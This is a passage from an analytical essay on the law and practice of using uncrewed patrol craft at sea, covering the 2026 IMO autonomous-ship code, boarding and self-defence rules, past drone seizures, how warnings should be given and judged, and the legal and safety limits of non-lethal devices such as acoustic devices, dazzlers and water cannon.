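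The American reading is reasonable, but a navy cannot rely on neutral states to accept it, and a neutral master has only minutes to decide whether to obey. For wartime interceptions, it is safer to keep a crewed warship close enough to give the order in its own name and to use the uncrewed craft as the warship's boat. A coast guard in peacetime has an easier task because it can register the craft, mark it clearly, authorise it in writing and name the officer in charge without relying on Article 29.

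### What the IMO code settles

The code for autonomous ships that IMO adopted in May 2026 helps the American side on one point. A year earlier, Fletcher and colleagues had found no clear statement in international law that a remote operator could be a ship's master. The code keeps the master responsible even when not on board, so IMO, to which China belongs, has now accepted that a master can work remotely.

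However, the code excludes warships, according to Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which relies on an advance draft. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, also excludes them. The code deals with safety and gives no ship the power to stop another. It also cannot amend UNCLOS, and its preamble acknowledges the need to conform to it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation wants to gather experience with the voluntary version before adopting a binding one. It expects to adopt the binding version by July 2030, with entry into force in January 2032.

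Friedman also found a contradiction in the draft, which treats a function as autonomous if it runs without human intervention but also requires human oversight and calls for a minimum safe number of personnel on board. The draft also leaves unclear whether people have to staff a remote operations centre, the station from which a company runs such ships, or whether software there could communicate with software on the ship.

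That gap matters to a patrol that has to stop an uncrewed cargo ship. If the master is in an operations centre in another country, the patrol has to send the order to stop there, because nobody is aboard to hear a loudspeaker. If nobody is on duty at the centre, only a computer will receive the order. The patrol craft's rules therefore need a step for finding and calling the centre before anyone treats the ship's silence as a refusal.

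### Why boarding still needs people

Someone usually has to board a ship after it is stopped. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship may send a boat "under the command of an officer" to check the suspect ship's documents, and may then examine the ship further if suspicion remains. The boarding party has to read the papers, open the holds, question the crew, arrest suspects and steer the ship into port. No uncrewed vessel can yet do most of this, and a ship's crew could reasonably refuse to let a machine try.

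In the *I'm Alone* case the commissioners accepted reasonable force only for boarding a ship, searching it and bringing it in. If no boarding team can reach the ship, it is hard to see which of these purposes force would serve. Disabling the ship's engine could also leave people adrift in bad weather. Fletcher and colleagues report that, in the US view, an uncrewed vessel still has a duty to help people in distress, while under a British industry code operators should make "best endeavours" to inform the rescue authorities. The operator should therefore know where the nearest boarding team is and how long it will take to arrive before using any form of compulsion.

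An uncrewed craft can still make the boarding safer. Schmitt and Goddard describe several tasks from a US Navy plan. The craft can approach first to see whether the suspect ship opens fire. During the boarding, it can watch the far side of the ship for crew escaping or cargo being thrown overboard. It can also check under the hull for trapdoors and use its sensors to look for hidden people and chemical or nuclear material. None of these tasks requires the craft itself to have authority over the ship, because the boarding officer has that authority.

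### Whether force may protect a machine

A crew may shorten the warning sequence to save their own lives. A remote operator who waits risks losing only the boat, so an uncrewed vessel needs a different justification for shortening it. The justifications usually offered are the vessel's value as state property, the technology it carries and its mission.

Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, made a detailed case for defending uncrewed machines in the Naval Law Review (2021). The article begins with 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that cost about $176 million, over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump reportedly ordered air strikes and then called them off. In January 2020, after killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States told the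 Security Council that the shooting down of the Global Hawk was one of a series of armed attacks that justified the killing.

Stamper argues that a state may defend its warships and military aircraft anywhere because they represent the state whether or not anyone is aboard. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, offers some support. The experts agreed that a cyber operation that caused significant damage to property could be grave enough to count as an armed attack, even if it hurt nobody. Stamper also worries that a hostile state may see uncrewed craft, which "have no mothers" in a phrase the article borrows, as a low-risk way to test an opponent.

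Precedent gives much less support than theory for using force to defend an uncrewed vessel. Stamper reviewed the letters states sent to the Security Council up to 2018 to justify using force in self-defence. They often mentioned destroyed property, but each case also involved a breach of territory or a danger to life. America's allies stayed silent on its legal claim about the Global Hawk, and a UN special rapporteur called the claim "questionable". The lawyers Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson thought most observers would accept only a response short of military force, partly because the attack could not have killed anyone.

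This debate is about when one state may strike another, which is for governments to decide. The drafter's narrower question is whether the craft's gun may fire at people trying to board it or tow it away. If they are smugglers or protesters, police standards apply, and the UN Basic Principles do not permit firing at people just to avoid losing a patrol boat.

The Naval Law Review article would allow immediate defensive fire against another state's forces to protect the craft, such as destroying an incoming missile. This is easy to accept because shooting down a missile kills nobody. Even then, Stamper would have the operator use warning shots and other graduated measures if there is time. The article also advises states not to use force first to prevent an attack that threatens only a machine, unless the attack is imminent, because the loss of one machine is rarely irreparable.

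Sensitive technology is a stronger ground for force than price. Stamper notes that the *Sanremo Handbook* provides for rules that allow deadly force to protect specified property, such as classified equipment. Seizure of such equipment may do more harm than its destruction, because the other side can study it. But force has to be necessary, and a navy can also protect its secrets by leaving classified equipment off craft that patrol alone, encrypting the data, and giving the operator a command that erases it. A navy that did none of this would struggle to show that it had no alternative to shooting a boarder to protect a hard drive.

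An uncrewed craft's mission can be a strong reason to defend it, but usually only because people depend on that mission. Stamper gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft destroyed while flying with a carrier group through a strait, where the attacker may also threaten the ships and their crews. In the opening case, a boat that rams the patrol craft may be clearing its path to the tankers. The operator is then defending the tankers' crews and may skip warnings as far as the danger to them requires. If the craft is only measuring water temperature or filming smugglers, the state may lose some data and a few weeks' work if it is destroyed, and the operator should give the full sequence of warnings.

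An uncrewed craft can also accept risks that a crewed one cannot. It can turn away late, let a boat come alongside to find out what its crew wants, or keep broadcasting warnings while someone climbs aboard. If all that fails, the operator can give up the craft and record who took it.

### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces took an American uncrewed underwater vehicle from the South China Sea, 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The crewed survey ship operating it, the USNS *Bowditch*, was nearby. China said it had acted to protect the safety of navigation and complained about frequent American reconnaissance in what it called its waters. The United States called the device a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. Neither side fired, and China returned the device to an American warship about five days later.

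The American legal position was sound even if the device was not a vessel, because, as Schmitt and Goddard point out, state property in non-commercial government service has its own immunity. This immunity helped the diplomats argue for the device's return, but it did not prevent the seizure.

Iran took US Navy craft twice in 2022. Late on 29 August, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship, the *Shahid Baziar*, began towing away a Saildrone Explorer in the Persian Gulf. The Explorer is a small wind-powered craft that carries cameras and other sensors but no weapons. The US Navy sent the patrol ship USS *Thunderbolt* and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the craft go after about four hours. On 1 September, the Iranian warship *Jamaran* took two more Explorers out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers, the *Nitze* and the *Delbert D. Black*, closed in and talked to the Iranian crew by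 radio, and the Iranians put both craft back in the water the next morning. Iran said the craft had endangered shipping. US officials said cameras were missing from the craft when Iran returned them.

The US Navy said that the Explorer taken in August used commercially available technology and held no sensitive or classified information. The Navy could therefore be patient, which is a good reason to equip lone patrol craft the same way. In both Iranian cases, the response also depended on crewed ships, which went to the scene and negotiated.

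None of the seized craft was armed. If a patrol craft carries a machine gun, a boarding party tying a line to it has to guess whether someone will fire the gun, and the party's own ship may shoot first to protect its people. Arming a craft to prevent its seizure could therefore get sailors killed in what would otherwise be a dispute over lost equipment. The rules should at least forbid fire against boarders who threaten only the craft, and the operator should tell the boarders that it won't fire on them for this if saying so would calm the situation.

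### How decision makers react to the loss of a machine

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to test whether losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. Teams of US military personnel faced the same crisis, in which another state shot down an American surveillance aircraft, except that some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others a drone. The Naval Law Review article cites results in which every team that lost a pilot approved strikes on the attacking state and no team that lost only a drone did. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and examines both calculation and emotion as possible causes.

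Because the games varied only in whether the aircraft had a crew, there is good reason to think that the pilot's death caused the difference. They are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in a real crisis, because each team produces only one decision, however many players it has, and the players do not have to face voters or a dead pilot's family. The games also involved aircraft rather than ships, and the players decided whether to retaliate after an attack, not whether to shoot during one.

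*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame whose players represented states in a future crisis in East Asia, where autonomous systems were widely used. The report concludes that crewed systems might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The exercise was exploratory, so it can suggest how things might go wrong but not how often.

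The two findings are compatible. People may hold back after losing a machine, as Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams did, but an uncrewed craft that returns fire automatically would give them no chance to do so.

Real decisions have mostly followed the same pattern. Stamper lists four incidents between 2012 and 2019 in which China or Iran seized, shot at or destroyed American uncrewed craft, and the United States did not immediately use armed force after any of them. After the loss of the Global Hawk, Trump said that having no pilot aboard "made a big, big difference". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had earlier warned Iran that a single American death would bring a military response. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States protested, released video of the encounter and continued its flights.

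The losses over Yemen in 2025 are harder to interpret. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, shot down seven US Reaper drones in less than six weeks that spring, according to US defence officials. The United States was already bombing the Houthis over their attacks on shipping, so its strikes do not show how it would have reacted to losing the drones alone.

A government that holds back at first may still rely on the incident later. The United States did not launch a missile strike over the loss of its Global Hawk in June 2019, but six months later it listed the incident as an armed attack to help justify killing Soleimani. An operator who loses a craft should therefore preserve the evidence even if nobody intends to respond.

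This record is a reason for drafters to keep the craft's own power of self-defence narrow. When senior officials had time to think, they usually decided that a lost machine was not worth killing for. A rule that lets the craft fire on people to save itself would commit officials in advance to a choice they have tended to reject. Other navies and smugglers will notice this restraint and may take more craft. A state can limit the harm by using cheap craft with nothing secret aboard, and by keeping a crewed ship close enough to go and ask for them back.

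## Giving a warning and judging whether it was ignored

An uncrewed craft can wait longer, but the extra time is useful only if the people in the other boat receive a warning, understand it and can still obey it. If the boat keeps coming, the operator has to judge whether its crew are defying the warning or did not receive or understand it.

### What a warning has to contain

A crew needs to know who is giving the order, what to do and what will happen if they don't comply. In the opening case, the craft might broadcast: "Motorboat heading north towards the tanker anchorage, this is the coast guard. You are entering a closed area. Stop your engines now, or we will stop you and board." The message takes about 15 seconds at a slow, clear 120 words a minute.

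The warning begins by describing the boat, because a crew that hears only "unknown vessel" on a shared channel may assume the call is for somebody else. "Stop your engines" is a better demand than "keep clear", because the operator can check on radar whether the boat has slowed, and a crew told to keep clear may think it already is. The warning should state what will actually happen next if the crew does not comply, so the stated consequence changes as the sequence goes on.

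The message also has to be in a language the crew knows. A craft can carry recordings in every language common in its area, but each one adds another 15 seconds to the warning. Recordings can't answer questions, so an operator has to be listening in case the crew replies. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, the drilling rig's crew asked the gunboat crews where to go.

Finally, a warning must leave the crew enough distance to obey it. If the people in a boat doing 30 knots take ten seconds to understand a warning and throttle back, they will travel 154 metres in that time. If the rules set 200 metres as the closest safe distance, a warning that ends with the boat less than about 350 metres away comes too late, because even a crew that obeys will come within 200 metres.

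### How each signal fails

The first call is usually made by VHF radio on channel 16, which ships use for distress and for making contact. Radio carries much further than a loudspeaker and lets the crew reply. But many small boats have no radio, and others have theirs switched off or on the wrong channel. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Radio Watchkeeping Regulations* gives the example of a charter boat that missed a severe storm warning because its radio was on the wrong channel, and then sank with loss of life.

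Silence on channel 16 can be lawful. *Watch required by voluntary vessels* (2020), a rule from the US radio regulator, the FCC, lets recreational boats listen for calls on channel 9 instead. Boats with digital selective calling, which sets off an alarm in the receiving radio, may monitor channel 70 instead of 16. An operator who gets no answer on 16 should therefore try the other channels before concluding anything about the crew.

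The International Code of Signals allows ships to communicate without a common language. It assigns fixed meanings to letters and short groups, which a ship can send by flag, light, sound or radio. The letter L means "You should stop your vessel instantly", and K means "I wish to communicate with you", according to Naval Marine Archive's *Single letter signals*. A crew can also answer in code. EGMDSS's *International Code of Signals*, a list of selected examples, includes ZL, which means that a signal was received but not understood.

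The code has a ready-made threat of force, the group SN, whose printed wording IMO (2022) corrected. It orders the ship to stop and adds, "If you disobey I shall open fire on you." It also forbids the crew to use the radio or lower boats, so a crew that obeys will not reply by radio. The letter L with a spoken warning is a better choice for a patrol that wants an answer.

Flags can't be seen in the dark, and people in small boats may not know what they mean. The *Wolcott*'s commander hoisted the right flags before firing on the *I'm Alone* in 1929, but he was dealing with an experienced captain he had already spoken to.

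Sirens, flashing lights and loudspeakers can reach a boat with no radio. Most people recognise a blue flashing light and a siren as police, whatever language they speak. But wind and engine noise easily drown out a voice, and a searchlight can dazzle the person steering and hide whoever is behind it. Red flares are distress signals, so a crew might turn towards them to help. Fog makes lights, flares and flags harder to see.

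Bernard Miranda, who commanded Singaporean naval task groups in the Gulf, set out the usual order of warnings in RSIS's *Warning at Sea* (2017). A ship starts with its radio, horn and powerful lights, then uses a longer-range acoustic device (the next section covers the use of these devices to compel). It then uses smoke and flares, which Miranda thought it "hard not to notice", and finally warning shots. His view of smoke and flares is reasonable in clear weather, but a rule that treats a flare as proof that the other vessel noticed the warning needs an exception for fog.

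Another vessel's crew sees nobody on the deck of an uncrewed craft and may not realise that anyone can hear them. The craft should carry clear markings and a blue light, and should normally broadcast its name and position on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which other ships' receivers display. The operator should also tell the crew that a person is listening.

### The frigate and the yacht

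A crew can respond to a signal without the sender noticing, as a misunderstanding in the English Channel shows. On 16 June 2026 Jane and Alan Kelvey, a retired British couple, were sailing their 12-metre yacht *Bright Future* to Cherbourg. In fog about 20 nautical miles south of the Isle of Wight, they came close to the Russian frigate *Admiral Grigorovich*, whose crew fired warning shots. Nobody was hurt.

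Russia's defence ministry said the frigate's crew had tried to contact the yacht, then launched flares and sounded signals, and finally fired small arms across its bow. Lawless and Melley (2026), in *UK investigates after a Russian warship fired warning shots near a yacht*, reported that Britain's defence ministry also said the crew had tried to make contact and had fired to prevent a possible collision.

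The Kelveys agreed they had heard the horn, but Jane Kelvey said the frigate's crew had neither launched flares nor called the yacht by radio, according to UK Defence Journal's *Yacht couple reject Russian frigate account of shots*. The couple also said they were going to miss the frigate. They insisted they had been by the radio throughout and would have heard a call, according to Meduza's *A Russian warship fired warning shots at an elderly British couple* (2026).

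Accounts of the distance differ by a factor of three. Russia put it at 150 metres when the shots were fired, while a source familiar with the incident put it at about 457 metres, according to MarineLink's *Russian Frigate Fired Warning Shots to Avert Yacht Collision* (2026). A yacht sailing at an assumed six knots would cover 150 metres in about 50 seconds and 457 metres in about two and a half minutes. If the second figure is right, the frigate had time to try something else before firing. A British patrol ship was monitoring the frigate, so the Royal Navy may have radar or radio records that would help establish the distance.

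The horn is the only signal both sides agree the frigate gave. *Warning shots fired at yacht* (Meer, 2026) reports that the couple took its five blasts to mean "Have you seen us?" They turned two degrees to port to show that they had. But under the collision regulations, five short blasts mean that the signalling vessel doubts the other is doing enough to avoid a collision. A two-degree turn moves a yacht's track sideways by only about 16 metres over 457 metres, so the frigate's crew could easily have missed it. An unnamed British military source quoted by Meduza thought the turn was probably insufficient.

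About a minute later, by Jane Kelvey's account, the frigate gave five more blasts, immediately followed by four or five shots. The shots made the couple start their engine and turn the yacht 90 degrees, but they came too soon after the second set of blasts for the couple to respond to the horn alone.

The frigate's other signals were also poor. It was not broadcasting on AIS, and Alan Kelvey realised it was Russian only when the yacht got close, according to 1News' *UK couple describe Russian warship firing shots near their yacht* (2026). The horn blasts didn't tell the couple which way to turn. If the frigate was drifting without power, as TheJournal.ie's *British couple say Russian warship firing warning shots near yacht was ‘scary’* (2026) reported, its crew could have sent the code group RU, which asks others to keep clear of a ship manoeuvring with difficulty. The Kelveys, however, thought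 the frigate was holding its position deliberately.

UK Defence Journal reported that after the shots, Jane Kelvey wanted to radio the coastguard but held off because the frigate would have heard. A frightened crew may therefore stay off the radio on purpose. If the Russian account is right, an automatic log would have recorded that the yacht ignored the radio, flares and horn, although the people aboard were on their way to France for a sailing holiday.

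Before recording a warning as ignored, an operator should look for small or unexpected responses, such as a slight turn, a drop in speed or someone waving. If the response is inadequate, the operator should describe it in the next message, for example, "You have turned, but you must turn further."

### Dividing up the seconds

The yacht was slow, so its crew and the frigate's had minutes to work out what the other meant. A fast boat leaves much less time. At 30 knots, it covers 15.4 metres a second. A patrol that has to stop the boat at least 200 metres away has about 117 seconds from the moment the boat is at 2,000 metres, and about 52 seconds from 1,000 metres.

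The following time budget divides the longer period for a boat heading straight in. The timings are invented and assume that the operator is already watching and the link is working.

| Step | Seconds to decide and act | Seconds to wait | Total so far | Boat's distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio hail with order to stop | 15 | 10 | 25 | 1,610 m |
| Siren, lights and loudspeaker, with notice of warning shots | 15 | 10 | 50 | 1,230 m |
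| Warning shots | 15 | 5 | 70 | 920 m |
| Final warning of fire at the engine | 10 | 10 | 90 | 610 m |
| Disabling fire | 20 | 0 | 110 | 300 m |

The full sequence fits with seven seconds to spare. It no longer fits if the boat is closer than about 1,900 metres when the patrol starts, or if the boat does more than about 32 knots. Repeating the radio and loudspeaker messages in a second language adds 30 seconds, so the patrol would have to start when the boat is about 2,360 metres away.

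From 1,000 metres, the patrol has to combine steps. With its siren and lights on, it could send one message by radio and loudspeaker together, ordering the boat to stop and warning that the patrol will otherwise fire at the engine. That takes 25 seconds including the wait, and disabling fire takes another 20. The total of 45 seconds fits in the time available but leaves none for warning shots or a second chance to obey. Inside about 900 metres, there isn't enough time even for this shortened sequence.

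The operator could save up to ten seconds by considering the next step while waiting for the crew to respond. But someone who has already decided to fire may not notice the boat beginning to slow. Any approval given during the wait should lapse if the boat changes course or speed.

The operator may not fire just because time has run out. If the boat is only suspected of smuggling, the operator should keep warning it and let it pass the line.

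Starting the warnings further out is a better way to gain time. Miranda pointed out that navies already use uncrewed craft with small acoustic devices to ward off threats at a greater distance from valuable ships. Giving the first warning 1,500 metres further from the tankers gains about 97 seconds if the approaching boat is travelling at 30 knots, nearly enough for a second full warning sequence. A crewed boat could do the same, but its crew would be in more danger if the approaching boat carried explosives.

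### How much an ignored warning shows

Even when there is time for every step, the operator still has to interpret the boat's response. According to US Navy guidance reproduced by Integrated Publishing, ignoring a warning shot is usually a clear sign of hostile intent. Whether that is right depends on how often innocent boats also ignore warning shots and how common hostile boats are.

In this invented example, one approaching boat in 1,000 is hostile. Hostile boats ignore the radio 95% of the time, the loudspeaker and lights 95%, and warning shots 90%. Innocent boats ignore the same warnings 40%, 10% and 2% of the time. The table starts with a million approaching boats and shows how many have ignored every warning so far at each step.

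| Stage | Hostile boats still coming | Innocent boats still coming | Chance that such a boat is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the radio | 950 | 399,600 | 0.2% |
| After loudspeaker and lights | 903 | 39,960 | 2% |
| After warning shots | 812 | 799 | 50% |

Each step multiplies the odds of hostility by the rate at which hostile boats ignore the warning, divided by the rate for innocent boats. That ratio is about 2.4 for the radio, 9.5 for the loudspeaker and lights, and 45 for the warning shots. The odds therefore go from 1 in 999 to roughly even:

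(1/999) × (0.95/0.40) × (0.95/0.10) × (0.90/0.02) ≈ 1.02

Radio silence is weak evidence that a boat is hostile because many innocent boats are silent too. Warning shots are the strongest test in the example, but half the boats that ignore all three warnings are innocent. The 45-second sequence leaves out warning shots, and only about 2% of the boats that ignore it are hostile, or about 44 innocent boats for every hostile one.

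The answer also depends heavily on what share of boats are hostile to begin with. If it is one in 100, perhaps because intelligence officers have warned of an attack on that port, the final chance rises to 91%. If it is one in 10,000, as it might be off a busy fishing harbour, the final chance is only 9%. The Navy's rule of thumb could therefore be sound at the threatened port but badly wrong off the fishing harbour.

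The calculation also assumes that each warning is an independent test, which repeated radio calls are not. Software that multiplied the odds by 2.4 after every unanswered call would put the chance of hostility at about 85% after ten calls. But an innocent boat with a broken radio will miss all ten calls for the same reason. If every silent innocent boat had a broken radio, the chance of hostility after ten calls would be 0.2%, the same as after one.

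Repeating a call is still worthwhile, since someone may have been below deck or talking to another ship. US forces called some ships repeatedly during the Iran blockade, as a later section describes. A large ship with a working radio and a watchkeeper has less excuse for silence than a fishing boat. But the operator should count repeated unanswered calls on one channel as little more than a single piece of evidence, and switch to a signal that does not depend on the radio.

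Different signals can also fail for the same reason. A crew in a closed cabin beside a loud engine may miss both the loudspeaker and the shots, and a helmsman who believes he is already steering clear may disregard every warning. If 20% of the innocent boats that ignored the first two warnings also ignore the shots, instead of 2%, the final chance that the boat is hostile falls from 50% to about 9%.

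A percentage alone is not enough to decide whether to fire. A coast guard can take some steps to enforce the law without proof that a boat is hostile, but it needs much better evidence to fire at people in self-defence. The boat's behaviour may provide some of that evidence, for example if it changes course to follow a tanker that is moving away.

### Two minutes off Jebel Ali

On 16 July 2012 a security team aboard the USNS *Rappahannock*, a US Navy refuelling ship, fired a .50-calibre machine gun at a fishing boat about ten miles off Jebel Ali, near Dubai, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy's first statement, CENTCOM's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), said the team had used a series of non-lethal measures and "repeatedly attempted" to warn the boat away. The next day, Schuler's *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout*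 (2012) reported that the boat had ignored verbal warnings, radio warnings and warning shots.

The Navy's investigation, released in April 2013, gave a shorter list of the team's warnings: a laser warning device and .50-calibre warning shots, according to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*. The encounter lasted less than two minutes, which the Navy said had limited the team's use of other methods.

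Survivors said they had received no warning. "We know warning signs and sounds and there were none," Muthu Muniraj said in Dunya News' *India fishermen deny US ship warned them in UAE shooting*. He added that "we were speeding up to try and go around them". Another survivor, G. Murugan, told The Hindu that the Americans had given the fishermen no time "to demonstrate our innocence".

The two accounts may be compatible, because the fishermen may not have noticed the warnings. According to the investigation, the team fired tracers, rounds that glow in flight, as the boat headed towards the ship's bow. A crew travelling at speed might have missed both the laser and the tracers. *No Warning before Gulf Shooting* reports that four of the eight people aboard were in the cabin. The team also used the same type of gun for the warning shots and the lethal fire, so the fishermen may have experienced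 the two as one sudden burst.

The two crews could also have understood the boat's acceleration in opposite ways. The fishermen said they sped up to get past the ship, but to the sailors a boat speeding towards the bow looked like an attack. The sailors had reason to worry, since suicide bombers in a small boat had killed 17 of their colleagues aboard the USS *Cole* in 2000. The Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013) reported the investigation's estimate that the fishing boat was doing more than 28 knots and came within 23 metres of the ship. The gunner opened fire moments before the order, and told investigators he had not known how much harm might come to the ship if he didn't fire.

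The Navy concluded that the team had reasonably judged the boat to be an imminent threat. Dubai's police chief had said early on that the boat was on its right course and posed no danger. The Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates, so its finding does not settle the dispute over what the fishermen could see and hear.

At 28 knots, a boat covers about 1,700 metres in two minutes. Under the invented time budget above, a prepared team would have had time for a radio call and a loudspeaker message before the warning shots. But that assumes the team recognised the problem at the start of the two minutes, and sailors near a busy port cannot challenge every boat. An uncrewed craft stationed ahead of the ship could have started the warning earlier, and its operator could have let the boat pass close to the craft to see what the boat did next.

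The National reported that the Navy paid compensation to the dead man's family and smaller sums to the three wounded men. The survivors' lawyers denied that the US authorities had paid the men anything, and the three sued the Pentagon in Dubai in 2014, according to gCaptain's *Injured Indian fishermen seek compensation over 2012 USNS Rappahannock shooting*.

After the shooting, the Emirati transport authority and the US Navy distributed leaflets in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam to tell boat crews to stay away from naval vessels and heed lasers, flares and warning shots. A coast guard that plans to use uncrewed craft could do the same before the first patrol, with pictures of the craft and recordings of their sirens. Fewer innocent crews would then ignore the signals, so the operator would have better grounds for suspecting a crew that did.

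## Using non-lethal means

A crew may understand a warning and still refuse to obey it. The patrol can then apply more pressure without firing a gun, using sound, light, water, rope or its own hull. An operator ashore will usually find it harder than a patrol crew alongside to see when one of these hurts someone.

### Sound and light

A long-range acoustic device is a loudspeaker that sends speech or a shrill alarm tone in a narrow beam. Genasys, which makes the best-known model, claims in *LRAD Superyacht Applications* (2024) that the device can extend a ship's security zone to 3,000 metres. That looks optimistic against a speedboat, because the sound level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, according to the company's *LRAD Safety Statement* (2024).

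The table applies that rule to a device that produces 150 decibels at one metre, an assumed figure for a large model. The last column gives the longest daily exposure that NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, recommends at each level.

| Distance | Sound level | Longest daily exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 130 dB | About 1 second |
| 32 m | 120 dB | 9 seconds |
| 100 m | 110 dB | 90 seconds |
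| 320 m | 100 dB | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 m | 90 dB | 2.5 hours |

At 3,000 metres the level is about 80 decibels, before wind and air absorb some of it. Someone on a quiet deck might hear that, but someone beside a loud outboard probably would not. At close range, the sound can damage hearing. NIOSH set its limits for exposure over a working lifetime, so one short blast above them will not necessarily injure anyone. However, Pittsburgh paid $72,000 to a bystander who said that a police device had damaged her hearing at a protest in 2009. An uncrewed craft can easily carry such a device, but its software should lower the volume as the vessels get closer, because the operator can't hear how loud it is for the people on the other boat.

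Long-range acoustic devices have a mixed record against determined attackers. The crew of the cruise ship *Seabourn Spirit* used one while escaping from pirates off Somalia in 2005, but the ship also sped up and turned away, so it is unclear how much the device helped. In 2008 pirates captured the tanker *Biscaglia* even though its guards had one.

A laser dazzler produces glare that a helmsman can't see past. It can work over hundreds of metres, especially at night, but at short range the same beam can burn the retina. Take a 0.25-watt green beam that widens by two metres for every kilometre it travels. The usual safety limit for a quarter of a second, roughly the time people take to blink, is about 25 watts per square metre. The beam spreads its power over a circle of radius 0.001*d* at distance *d*, so it reaches the limit where

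0.25 / (π × (0.001*d*)²) = 25, or *d* ≈ 56 metres.

That is the safe distance for the naked eye. Seven-power binoculars can gather up to 49 times as much light, which increases the safe distance to nearly 400 metres, and a lookout who sees a strange light at sea is quite likely to pick up binoculars. An uncrewed craft can use a dazzler if a rangefinder switches off the beam when the target is closer than the longer distance, but a dazzled helmsman may be unable to steer where the patrol wants him to go.

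Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently and requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers. China, the Philippines and the United States have all joined it. A dazzler that causes only temporary glare is lawful under the protocol. The protocol protects naked eyes and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not a lookout using binoculars. The convention was written for armed conflict. In peacetime, the general limits on force in *Saiga* would apply to a coast guard that blinded a smuggler, even if the smuggler was using binoculars.

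In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at the bridge of the Philippine patrol ship *Malapascua* and temporarily blinded some of the crew, according to *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal* (2024) from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank. China said the Chinese crew had used hand-held devices to measure the ship's distance and speed and to signal directions.

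### Water, ropes and hulls

A ship's water cannon is often a firefighting pump with a large nozzle. Under FiFi 1, a common standard for firefighting ships, each nozzle must throw 1,200 cubic metres of water an hour at least 120 metres. Corrales (2024), in *PCG*, cites an estimate by SeaLight, a Stanford University project, that a blast at 220 pounds per square inch could easily knock sailors into steel bulkheads or overboard. Nobody had measured the Chinese water jets that prompted the article.

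Few small uncrewed craft could carry a cannon of that size. At 220 pounds per square inch, water leaves the nozzle at about 54 metres a second, and a flow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour would push back on the craft with a force of nearly two tonnes. A pump delivering 1,000 litres a minute at the same pressure would push back with only about 95 kilograms of force. A medium-sized uncrewed boat could withstand that, though it would have to come closer for the jet to be effective. The operator would also need a clear enough view to keep the jet off people and windows.

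Fouling lines are ropes or nets that float in a boat's path and wind round its propeller. The patrol has to get close to use one, whether it tows the line across the boat's bow or fires it from a launcher. A fouling line can stop an engine without gunfire, which makes it the nearest substitute for disabling fire. It is less dependable against a waterjet, which has no exposed propeller, or an outboard motor, which the crew can tilt up and cut free. A boat that stops abruptly at 30 knots can throw its passengers overboard, and it then drifts. Uncrewed craft suit this task because cutting across a fast boat's bow is dangerous for a crew, provided that the craft doesn't foul its own propeller.

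Blocking means putting the patrol vessel in the other boat's way, and shouldering means pressing against its side to turn it. A light uncrewed craft can't push a trawler off course, and at speed it is dangerous in a collision. A two-tonne craft at 30 knots has as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 64 kilometres an hour. A crew that sees an empty boat racing towards it may also reasonably take it for a one-way attack boat and open fire. If an uncrewed craft blocks at all, it should do so slowly, with its lights on and its operator explaining over the loudspeaker what it is doing.

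The collision regulations still apply during blocking. The 2016 tribunal that rejected China's claim to historic rights also considered two encounters near Scarborough Shoal in 2012, when Chinese government ships cut close across the paths of Philippine ships at speed. It found that China had broken several of the regulations, including those on safe speed and avoiding collisions. It also found that the regulations prevail where they conflict with the operational needs of law enforcement. Under the tribunal's reasoning, it would be very hard to defend software that deliberately steers an uncrewed craft into a collision course, even if the craft turns away at the last moment.

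Blocking can also kill the people who do it. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship chasing the Philippine patrol ship *Suluan* struck a Chinese destroyer that was trying to cut the *Suluan* off. The impact crushed the coast guard ship's bow. The Maritime Executive's *Filipino Fishermen Hurt as Chinese Push Them Away from Disputed Shoal* (2025) cited reports that four Chinese sailors had probably died, while a Philippine count put the number at three. China's coast guard said it had driven the Philippine ships away but did not mention the collision.

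### What the word "non-lethal" changes in law

Calling a device "non-lethal" changes very little in law. The term describes what its designers intended, and a patrol must still show that using the device was necessary and proportionate. Hitting a wooden fishing boat with a water jet that can bend steel could be excessive if the crew is only suspected of fishing without a licence.

Under a US Department of Defense directive (DoD 2013, later amended), non-lethal weapons should have "relatively reversible effects" and minimise deaths and lasting injuries, but they are not expected to eliminate either. A separate DoD instruction requires developers to characterise a weapon's effects on people. A drafter should ask for those results before approving a device, and check whether the tests resembled conditions in the craft's patrol area, including small boats with wet decks and possibly children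 aboard. The office that runs the DoD programme now calls these tools "intermediate force capabilities" (DoD, *Non-Lethal Weapons*), which is a more accurate name.

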